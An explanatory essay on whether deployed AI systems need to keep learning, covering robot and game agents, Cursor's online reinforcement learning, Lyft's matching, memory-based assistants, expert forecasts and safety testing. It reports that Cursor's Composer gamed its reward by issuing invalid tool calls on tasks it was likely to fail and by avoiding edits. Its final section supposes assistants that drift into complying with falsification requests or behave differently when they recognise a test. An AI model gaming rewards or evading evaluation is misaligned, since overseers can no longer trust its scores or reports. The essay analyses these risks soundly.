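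Amin and colleagues say they chose batch updates for convenience and see real-time updating as a promising next step. People still have to score attempts, make corrections and reset the scene. That much work may be reasonable in a factory, but few families would want to score 600 of their robot's attempts at laundry.

### Practice in virtual worlds

Google DeepMind automated more of this process in simulation. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that plays 3D games as a person does, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The agent is a version of the company's Gemini model, trained further on recordings of human players and then by reinforcement learning.

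That training was necessary because training on text and images had not made the models skilled at acting in a 3D world. Without the additional training, two Gemini models of the time succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of the game tasks, even after the researchers had worked hard on the models' instructions.

SIMA 2 learns a new game by practising in a loop. One Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task the agent could probably manage. The agent tries it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The agent then trains on its scored attempts. The model that sets the tasks can also identify the agent's weak skills and assign more practice on them.

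The researchers tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not been trained on. At first, the agent reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds, it passed all of them and scored higher on average than experienced human players.

Because Gemini provided both the training signal and the final scores, the agent could have learned to score higher without getting better at the tasks. The researchers had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In a second, more convincing experiment, the agent practiced on tasks that Gemini proposed, then followed a person's instructions and built a shelter within an hour, getting much further in the game than the original SIMA 2.

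Some of the learning carried over to new places. The agent practised in city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates virtual worlds as the agent moves through them. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised. These tasks mainly involved finding and reaching things, so the skill that transferred was fairly simple.

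SIMA 2 stores new skills in its weights, whereas Voyager kept its Minecraft skills as code outside the model. Like RECAP, SIMA 2's method alternates between gathering attempts and training on them, and DeepMind ran the rounds. The agent's memory during play is short because a long context would make it react too slowly.

The main game training, which came before any of this practice, lowered the original Gemini model's scores by 8% on a coding test, 15% on mathematics and 20% on science, even though the researchers had mixed ordinary Gemini data into the training to protect those abilities. They call the losses minor, but a 20% drop in science is large if the same model also has to answer questions.

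### Whether the body itself matters

Most of the reasons for a robot to keep learning also apply to software agents. Just as a robot encounters new equipment, the shipping firm's agent has to work with a new accounting program when the firm changes its software. Like a robot, it can't reset the scene, because nobody can unsend an email to the port office. Both kinds of agent need to keep learning because conditions change in ways nobody could have described in advance, and because the agents work long enough for the learning to be useful.

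In one respect, having a body makes lasting learning less necessary. Friction and gravity follow the same laws in every home, so a developer can simulate almost any slippery floor before the robot encounters one, but no one has a simulator for the port office's habits. A worn joint also affects every movement the robot makes, while an unwritten rule about customs forms may come up twice a year.

Learning is harder with a body because experience is slow and expensive to gather, and mistakes can hurt people. Many physical skills are also hard to put into words, so a robot probably can't rely on written notes as much as an office agent can. Continual learning has risks too, such as the loss of plasticity that ruined the simulated ant's walking.

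Constant adjustment could also hide a fault. A robot that compensates for a failing bearing might seem to work normally until the bearing breaks. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists learning from operation "without concealing hardware drift" among the problems of running robots reliably at scale.

Different needs in the same home may call for different kinds of learning. A frozen policy can adjust to a wet floor from its recent movements. A note is enough to record where the family keeps its plates. A skill that many homes need, such as using a popular new oven, can wait for the developer's next round of training, which can draw on the experience of many robots. The developer could also train skills specific to one home, such as the exact lift and pull that opens a warped door, if the family were willing to share its recordings. Changing the weights on the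 robot would be most useful where the recordings have to stay private, the connection is poor, or the robot can't wait for the next update.

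## Evidence from systems in use

Physical Intelligence retrained its robots between batches of attempts. Some software companies similarly retrain widely used products every few hours. Most general-purpose models stay unchanged until the developer replaces them, and rely on notes and search in the meantime.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor is a program for writing code. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the model runs on every action the user takes and handles over 400 million requests a day. Each suggestion it shows produces feedback without extra work, because the programmer either accepts it or doesn't.

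Bad suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only when *p* is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

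Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method. The model's choices are partly random, and training moves the weights *θ* in the direction that raises average reward fastest:

average of *R*(*s*,*a*) × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

Here *s* is the state of the code, *a* is the model's action, *R* is the reward, *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gave to that action, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to *θ*. The model becomes slightly more likely to repeat an accepted suggestion in similar code and less likely to repeat a rejected one.

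The average has to be taken over the current model's behaviour. After an update, the existing records come from the previous version, so Cursor releases the new version to users to collect fresh ones. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which about 25 to 33 million requests arrive.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests was the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the gain came from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want. For example, if programmers used to accept 30 out of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 out of 79 and have to ignore 49 instead of 70.

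A model might be able to learn this restraint once and then stop learning. Jackson and colleagues mention that in 2022 GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate model to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. GitHub later used reinforcement learning to teach a model which edits are bad, using an automatic grader instead of the live reactions that Cursor used. A new model described in GitHub's *The road to better completions* had a 12% higher acceptance rate, and users accepted and kept 20% more characters. Comparing these percentages with Cursor's would be misleading because the companies started from different models and showing fewer suggestions can by itself raise the acceptance rate.

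Cursor's figures for Tab compare one trained model with the one before it, and they would be the same if Cursor had stopped training the day it announced them. Behdin and colleagues nevertheless present Tab as an example of the benefits of agents that never stop learning.

### Composer

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. Developers train such models mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users are much harder to simulate than computers, so they also train Composer on sessions with real users.

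In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. This takes about five hours.

Cursor ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users over the same period. Edits by the improved Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses took 10.3% less time. This is better evidence than the Tab figures, because a change in the users or their projects would affect both versions. The quality gains are small, however. They show that more training on real sessions helped, but not that the training had to happen every five hours.

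Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task. Attempting the task then scores −0.6 on average, while issuing an invalid command scores 0. Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so Cursor started counting them as failures. The model also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since the reward didn't penalize it for code it didn't write. Cursor's engineers noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

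Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use, because real users are more likely to reject behavior that would pass a simulated test. Composer's weights change automatically, but people still have to notice and fix problems with the reward, which defines what counts as a good change.

### Lyft's driver matching

Lyft makes hundreds of millions of matches between drivers and riders each year. Behdin and colleagues describe a system that Lyft introduced in 2021, the first documented ride-matching algorithm to keep learning from its own results while in use. It updates its estimates of the future reward from having a driver in a particular situation.

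Suppose a driver could take a $15 ride to a quiet suburb, where the system predicts the driver will earn another $10 in the next hour, or a $12 ride to the city centre, where it predicts another $20. The ride to the city centre is better, with an expected total of $32 against $25. If a concert in the suburb ends and demand jumps, the next few matches raise the system's estimate for the suburb, and the ride there may become the better choice.

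Each match also moves a driver, which changes the matches available to everyone else. An ordinary A/B test would be misleading because both groups of riders would share the same drivers, so Lyft used switchback experiments, in which a whole market alternates between the old algorithm and the new one.

Lyft's new matching system let drivers complete millions more rides a year and reduced riders' waiting times. It also brought in over $30 million in extra annual revenue, though that is probably no more than about 15 cents a match. Lyft's researchers credit the gains to online learning, which is plausible because demand in a city can shift within an hour. The system's reward is also clear and arrives quickly, which fits the theoretical case for learning in deployment.

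The experiments still compared two complete systems, which may have differed in more than how often they learned. To measure the value of constant updating, Lyft would need to test the same system with its estimates updated only nightly or weekly.

### Products that add to their memory

*SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes a Bosch chatbot that answers maintenance questions on an active production line. Its lasting changes are stored in an external memory, a knowledge graph (a network of linked records). The system searches the graph for relevant past maintenance problems and puts them in a language model's context. The graph keeps changing as user feedback reveals gaps or errors. After the initial deployment, the developers handed the system over to the plant's IT team.

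By April 2026, the chatbot had answered 10,664 questions. Users flagged 529 answers, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400 of them were wrong, or 3.75% of all answers. The true error rate could be higher because nobody checked the answers that users didn't flag. A single figure for the whole period also can't show whether the answers improved as the graph grew. Even a fall in the rate of confirmed errors might only mean that users had become less willing to report mistakes.

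General-purpose assistants use simpler memories. Claude Code reads a project's instructions from a CLAUDE.md file and can load "skills", folders of instructions for particular jobs. Cursor lets users write standing rules, and ChatGPT can save facts about a user for later conversations. The shipping firm could record the port office's preferred customs form in one line of such a file. But another firm with the same problem wouldn't benefit unless someone shared the note. A change to Composer's weights, by contrast, reaches all its users at the next release.

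### How far replacement has gone

New models are released often enough to partly substitute for continual learning. According to a log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, added results for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and for five more of the company's main models over the following year, ending with GPT-5.4. At that rate, an employee who spent six months at the shipping firm would see two or three new versions of the software.

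METR summarises progress with the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model is likely to complete half the time. To find it, METR estimates how long each test task takes a skilled person and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurement in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to 1,000, the employee's six months of work, in about 17 months.

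Even then, the model would not necessarily match the employee. METR gives people and models the same self-contained instructions, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. An experienced employee might finish it much sooner by drawing on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code, advantages that continual learning would provide but the test leaves out.

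METR's time horizon measures learning within a single task. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. A frozen model can do this by keeping its discoveries in context. But METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so the horizon doesn't measure whether lessons carry over from one task to the next.

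Progress has been less impressive on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet they have improved at designing evaluations. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was borderline above METR's bar, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

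One explanation for the weakness is that the model lacks a METR researcher's years of experience finding out which evaluations turn out to be useful. Another is that reinforcement learning works less well when success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. Better training before release could fix the second problem without any learning afterwards. Giving a model METR's past evaluations and the staff's comments on them would help distinguish between these explanations, since a large improvement would point to missing experience.

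#### Work inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents complete, without human help, the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

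The agents' success roughly doubled or more within seven months, and OpenAI introduced new models during that time. Replacing the older models probably explains much of the gain. But researchers may also have written better instructions, given the agents better tools, or learned which tasks to give them.

The agents' success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs models for users. That code may have to fit a large private system with its own conventions, which the agents, like a new hire, wouldn't know. It may also be harder to write.

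The investor Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. According to Faisal, Naam estimates that the time horizon on real tasks at an 80% success rate is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam compares these estimates with horizons extrapolated from METR's data, which are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

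Missing experience could explain part of this gap, but so could the choice of tasks. For example, if 15% of the tasks researchers give an agent are impossible, it has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to the argument. The long horizons are also extrapolations from a general index of capabilities, not direct METR measurements of the same models.

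Real work can also have stricter standards than a test. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Some of the rejected changes may have broken conventions that a regular contributor would know. A frozen model could follow those conventions if somebody wrote them down, so the result doesn't show that the weights need to change.

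### A model for each firm

Cursor trains Composer on its users' combined sessions. This works well for habits that many programmers share, but a rule that matters to one firm has little effect on an average over billions of tokens. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work.

The difficulty is the amount of data needed. They report that users' reactions are a noisy signal and that training needs large batches to make progress. A firm with 20 programmers who each trigger 400 Tab requests a day would take more than eight years to produce the 25 million requests that Cursor receives in one short cycle. A firm might need far fewer requests to learn a handful of local habits, particularly if people scored the results carefully. Amin and colleagues' robots improved at a single task after a few hundred scored attempts.

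Testing would also cost more. A developer that updated separate models for 100 firms every five hours would have to test 480 new versions a day. Tests of general coding ability might not detect that a model had forgotten one firm's billing rules, so some tests would have to be specific to each firm.

Privacy is a reason not to train a shared model on a firm's sessions, because the model could expose the firm's code or customers' details to other users. A separate model for each firm would keep that information from other users but have much less data to learn from. A firm can avoid some of this trade-off by keeping its private facts in an external memory that it controls, while the developer trains general skills on data from customers who agree to share it.

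Trust was a further obstacle for Lyft, even though it controlled the whole system. Its researchers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and Lyft tested the new system extensively before using it everywhere.

### What a fair comparison would need

Behdin and colleagues set out to analyse successful examples, so these cases can show that learning after deployment is possible but not how often it works. A company that tried it and went back to a frozen model would also have less reason to publish the result.

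A better test would randomly assign users to three versions of the same model, one frozen, one trained further every month, and one updated every few hours. Suppose that after six months users accepted 30% of the frozen model's suggestions, 36% of the monthly model's and 37% of the constantly updated one's. A company that reported only the first and last figures could truthfully claim a gain of seven percentage points from continual learning, although monthly training would have provided six of them.

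The results would depend on the job. Lyft's monthly version might lose most of the benefit, because it would have no data about tonight's concert, while a code assistant's might lose very little. The test should also include a frozen model with a good external memory, because without that comparison the test can't show whether the lasting change has to be in the weights.

The success of frozen models is equally hard to interpret. An agent that completes 46% of its tasks might complete 60% if it remembered the previous month's work, or it might do no better. People also choose which tasks to give agents. If researchers keep the jobs that depend on long experience for themselves, the agents' success rate can rise even if they never attempt the work for which continual learning would matter most.

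OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. These decisions may stay with people because they have years of experience that the system hasn't accumulated, or because OpenAI wants people to stay in charge.

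## What experts expect, from interviews, surveys and forecasts

Nobody has published the comparison that would show whether deployed systems need to keep learning, so much of the debate rests on expert judgement. Experts disagree widely, partly because they mean different things by "continual learning".

### The video editor

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks workers are valuable largely because they learn on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist talked about examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem for deep learning. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because an employer doesn't have to build a special training programme for every small part of a person's job.

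In *Dario Amodei*, an interview from February 2026, Patel put the argument to Anthropic's chief executive. His example was his own video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. A language model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he had no way to help it improve as he would help an employee. In June 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building such language-model tools.

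Amodei replied that a sufficiently capable agent could watch the old interviews, read viewers' reactions, study past edits and question the staff. He thought the main obstacle was that agents didn't use computers reliably, and recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months.

More broadly, he said existing methods might make up for a lack of learning on the job. Pretraining and reinforcement learning give a model far wider knowledge than any person has, and in-context learning works like a person's learning on the job, though it is "a little weaker and a little short term". Together, he said, these methods "may just be enough" to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for vast numbers of AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners. He wasn't sure of that, but he was confident that the methods could generate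 trillions of dollars in revenue. He also said Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

Amodei pointed out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words, a comparison that suits text but not video editing. Patel estimates that one hour of video takes up about a million tokens (*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). A million-token context would therefore hold a third of a three-hour interview, with no room for earlier episodes.

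Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem rather than a research problem, but the engineering could be very hard. According to Patel's essay, the open model Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, so a million tokens take up about 320 gigabytes. Six months of screen recordings might fill 1.7 billion tokens, which would take up about 544 terabytes, nearly 4,000 times as much as the model's own weights. Compression could greatly reduce this, and an agent wouldn't have to keep every screenshot. But it would have to know what it could safely discard, and learning that is part of becoming a good editor.

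### Whether a codebase is a special case

Amodei's best evidence came from programming, where he said users of Claude Code rarely complained that the model hadn't spent a year at their company. Patel replied that programmers have an advantage most workers lack, because the codebase serves as an external memory. Amodei said this supported his view, because if a model can read the code and learn what a new engineer would take six months to learn, it has done that learning in its context.

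Amodei is right that some of what people learn slowly is already written down, and a model can read it. But code is an unusually good record. It determines what the program does, and the model can run the program to check its understanding. A video editor's files show which passages the editor cut, but often not why. The model would have to work out the reason from examples, or ask, and people can't always explain their taste until they see an edit they dislike.

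Even a codebase leaves things out, such as unwritten conventions, and maintainers may reject AI-written changes that break them even if the changes pass automatic tests. Patel mentioned a study in which experienced developers, working on projects they already knew, felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. One possible reason is that they knew things about their projects that weren't in the files for the tools to read. Amodei, whose company sells coding tools, answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable. He estimated that coding models gave an overall speed-up of 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

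Patel's team has since tried something close to what Amodei described. A sponsor's message with Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes a bot that opens the transcript of a rough cut, matches Patel's notes to the right moments, and suggests edits using a file of his preferences. The bot also sends him its top candidates for clips. The message is an advertisement, so it is poor evidence of quality, and it doesn't mention whether the suggestions improve from month to month. But the preferences file provides a written memory, which the job had seemed to lack. The team still employs editors, who now have less footage to sort through.

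The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who sided with Amodei, had offered to bet that Claude Opus 4.6 could do most of an editor's job, with some continuing supervision, after six months of keeping copious notes and getting as much human attention as a new editor would. He added that by then users would have moved to a newer model anyway. The notes would carry over to that model, but any changes to the old model's weights would be lost unless the developer found a way to transfer them.

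### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton argue in the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI is reaching the limits of human data. Developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the material that could improve a strong model, and human data can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. Experience doesn't run out in the same way, because an agent generates more advanced experience as it improves. Their main example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

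Silver and Sutton expect future agents to operate over long streams of experience instead of short, separate conversations. A health agent, for instance, could follow someone's sleep, exercise and diet for months and adjust its advice based on what worked. Its reward would come partly from measurements such as the person's resting heart rate, not only from a human judge's opinion of the advice.

Their argument about data supports learning by trial and error, but much of that learning can happen before release. AlphaProof, for example, could generate millions of proofs before any customers used it. The health agent is a better example of why learning after deployment might be needed, because no developer can find out in advance how a particular person will respond to drinking less coffee. Even then, the agent might be able to store what it learned in its notes.

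Sutton has since become more emphatic. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he says that "all learning is continual" and that the field is odd for needing a special term. In his estimate, language models cover only about 25% of what intelligence involves. He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", and expects the cure to come from the approach used in continual backpropagation. The experiments with that algorithm mainly tested learning, not remembering, so they don't establish that it can cure forgetting. Sutton also has a commercial interest in the question because he and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, a company formed to build agents that learn continuously from experience.

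In his June essay, Patel explains why some experience may be impossible to gather before release. Reinforcement learning works well when thousands of copies of an agent can attempt the same task in identical environments. Patel calls such tasks "grindable". He thinks computer use improved more slowly than coding partly because developers can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, though they can build imitation websites. Nobody can build an adequate imitation of an election, a court case or a new business. Their results may take years, and the agent can't go back and try a different decision.

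Patel calls it an open empirical question whether training on enough grindable tasks would produce an agent that can also handle tasks that aren't grindable. He suspects it wouldn't, citing Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may get worse when used with long ones. This is thin evidence, because Amodei was explaining a technical fault in long contexts, and Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

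Another complaint in the essay is that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve users and learn almost nothing from it. If so, continual learning would be worthwhile, but that doesn't make it necessary. As Lampinen cautions in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, no particular goal obviously requires it. To show that it is necessary, someone would have to name a goal that a frozen model with good notes couldn't reach. Winning an election is a more plausible example than proving a theorem.

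### Interviews and a small survey

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked experts what obstacles remained between current systems and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI able to automate most cognitive labour. For *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues interviewed experts inside and outside AISI, reviewed the literature and held a workshop with AISI researchers. They identified eight indicators of progress, including continual learning after deployment.

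Some experts interviewed for AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* thought that AGI would be impossible without continual learning. But AISI wanted to study near-term barriers, so it mostly chose people who believed that scaling up language models would be enough to reach AGI. Researchers who expect a new paradigm, as Sutton does, were therefore underrepresented, and the interviews can't show how common any view is in the field.

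Even some experts who were optimistic about current methods considered continual learning essential. They may have expected scaling to provide it, for example through longer contexts, which AISI lists as one way for models to become more adaptable.

Parts of the assessment quickly became outdated. Most interviewees agreed that a lack of original scientific insight was a major shortcoming, but the mathematical discoveries of 2026 have superseded that judgement. AISI also extrapolated that models would manage month-long software tasks by 2030, assuming that task length doubled every seven months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach that point around mid-2027.

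AISI suggested watching whether methods that let models adapt their own weights move from laboratory demonstrations into real products. Cursor's Composer is only a partial example because Cursor's engineers, not the model, designed the updates.

A survey of AI safety researchers, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, reported answers from nine people, not all of whom answered every question. Five of seven put the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years below 50%, and three of those five put it below 30%. Four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI would be a continual learner, and three of those four put the chance above 70%. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that can do, without help, tasks accounting for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.

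These answers can be consistent if the respondents expect transformative AI to take more than three years, or expect the first such system to appear before continual learners are common. The answers are also predictions, so they don't show whether respondents think transformative AI requires continual learning. Someone could expect the first transformative system to be a continual learner only because they think companies will add the ability as soon as they can.

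Six people are too few to represent the field. If one of the four who agreed had answered differently, the majority would have become a tie. The six weren't a random sample of AI safety researchers, but even if they had been, the true share who agreed could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 96%. The organisers also called the survey fairly low-effort. On every forecasting question, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

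### Checking the forecasts

Some predictions by better-known researchers are now old enough to check, at least in part.

In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, gave one of the most cautious forecasts. He said that agents couldn't yet replace employees and that fixing their faults would take about a decade. Willison (2025) quotes his complaint about their memory: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it."

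Two months later, Karpathy was leaving about 80% of his coding to agents, up from 20% in November, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February 2026, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the interview *Andrej Karpathy on code agents autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, he said that failures now often felt like the user's fault, for instance for giving poor instructions or not adding a good enough memory tool.

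Karpathy's description of coding agents was out of date within months. His ten-year forecast may still be right, because it runs to about 2035 and covers much more than programming. But agents became very useful to him without the continual learning he had said they lacked.

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic made a bolder forecast in December 2025, saying that continual learning would probably be solved "in a satisfying way" the following year. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, no public evidence shows that this has happened. Agents that keep notes still gain only modestly in tests, and often lose those gains as they rewrite the notes. In September, Patel asked three researchers what technical problem could prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the study of plasticity loss in language models, named a failure to solve continual learning as one possibility, though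 he thought the scenario unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed, and neither described the problem as solved.

Douglas's more recent comments describe a different kind of progress, in how much work models can do alone. Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026) reports his view that models can now do one or two days' work unaided, like a junior member of a team. Eighteen months earlier he had been writing code line by line. A model that could do this much would still be useful even if it remembered none of the work the next week.

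In February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that skills (stored instructions) and context would mostly solve continual learning, that this would be good enough, and that it would be clear within the year. He was right that frozen models would become much more useful, but his prediction that the matter would be clear looks wrong so far, since well-informed researchers still disagree. In his June essay, Patel rejects notes as a solution and compares them to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner try once and write advice for the next. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a response to Patel's 2025 essay, Mowshowitz accepts that memory and small weight updates don't allow radical changes, but thinks they can teach a system someone's preferences. This distinction is fair, because a preferences file may be enough for choosing clips but not for learning a skill like playing the saxophone.

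In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, the leading AI company is updating its best model's weights every day by early 2027. The group notes that this prediction isn't yet due. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it calculated that measurable trends were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, according to the LessWrong version, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Applying the same slowdown to the rest of the timetable would move daily updates to around the end of 2027.

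Composer already gets new weights more often than the model in the scenario. But it isn't the leading general model, and its small measured gains show that frequent updates don't guarantee fast learning. The scenario later describes a much more efficient way of learning from each solved task, which would be harder to achieve than a daily release.

### Different meanings of "solved"

Several of these forecasters could agree about what AI will do next year and still disagree about whether it will learn continually, because they define continual learning differently. The writer Dean Ball reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would search his old projects before starting a new one. It might recall that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months earlier, and plan for it. Ball regarded this as a kind of learning on the job that needed no breakthrough. Patel's definition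 in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay excludes it, because he requires deployment to change the model's weights.

Composer counts under Patel's definition, but it doesn't learn how a particular organisation works, which is what Patel wants. Byrnes's stricter definition requires a system to build new knowledge for itself, and might exclude both Composer and the kind of system Patel wants. Three people who expect exactly the same products could therefore answer the question "Will continual learning be solved by 2027?" with "it already is", "perhaps" and "almost certainly not".

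The LessWrong survey had this problem. Two respondents thought its definition seemed to require weight updates, which the organisers hadn't intended, and another found it too loose to support a forecast. One respondent gave a 40% chance of widespread continual learners within three years, but would have said about 65% if the question had counted working prototypes.

Forecasts about a particular task are easier to compare. *Hurtling through 2026* tracks how quickly models learn unfamiliar games. It estimated that Anthropic's Fable took about as long to beat one game as a typical ten-year-old would, and probably used much less computation. The comparison of computation assumes that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a leading model about 4 × 10¹¹ per token, so a model would have to process 2,500 tokens a second to use as much. Estimates of the brain's computing power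 are very uncertain, but anyone could measure the playing time. The paper also gave a 20% chance that in 2026 an AI would win the card game *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice. The AI could have no more practice than the person and no guides to the game in its training data.

In June 2025 Patel gave 2032 as his median date for an AI that could learn any white-collar job as well as a person does, using a video editor after six months on the job as his example. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028. In February 2026 Amodei had a hunch, to which he gave about even odds, that an AI editor would match a human one within one to three years, or by early 2029 at the latest. He was almost certain that it would happen within ten years.

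Patel may have moved closer to them. In a June 2026 essay, he imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI could work alongside someone for a week, get a thumbs up, and have what it learned distilled into its weights. He presents this as a possible scenario, not as a new median date.

Much of the gap between Patel's forecast of 2032 and Kokotajlo's of 2028 came from their views on AI research. Kokotajlo expected AI to become better than any human programmer and then speed up the search for better learning methods. On that view, frozen models could help invent continual learning.

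## What continued learning does to safety testing and regulation

Before a release, developers and government testers test a model on thousands of prompts to see, for instance, whether it would help someone make a weapon. The results describe one version of the model. If the system keeps learning, each customer soon has a different version, most of which nobody has tested.

Suppose a developer tests an office assistant on 300 requests to falsify a customs declaration, and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate on such requests were 1%, it would have only a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. The developer then sells the assistant to a shipping firm and a publisher, and each copy learns from whether the staff seem satisfied. When the shipping firm's copy refuses to change a form, staff often reply that they are authorized to change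 it. This is nearly always true, so the copy learns to comply when someone objects to a refusal. Nobody at the publisher mentions customs. Six months later, the shipping firm's copy might comply with 60 of the 300 test requests, while the publisher's copy might still refuse them all.

The original score is still correct for the developer's saved copy of the model, and testing that copy again would produce the same score. But the score no longer applies to the copy the shipping firm is using. The average failure rate of the two copies is 10%, which is not accurate for either one.

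The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose refusals weaken in much the same way, without any attacker. The assistant might also get better at breaking into computers because it works with security researchers, or learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one. Frequent testing could make the last problem worse if the assistant learned from the tests. Testers could avoid this by testing a copy with its learning switched off.

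### Drift during further training

These are imagined cases, but researchers have measured similar changes. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested four small language models that already had safety training, before and after further training on mathematics or programming. The tests covered 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness and willingness to be shut down. Supervised finetuning changed the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers changed them by 1.53.

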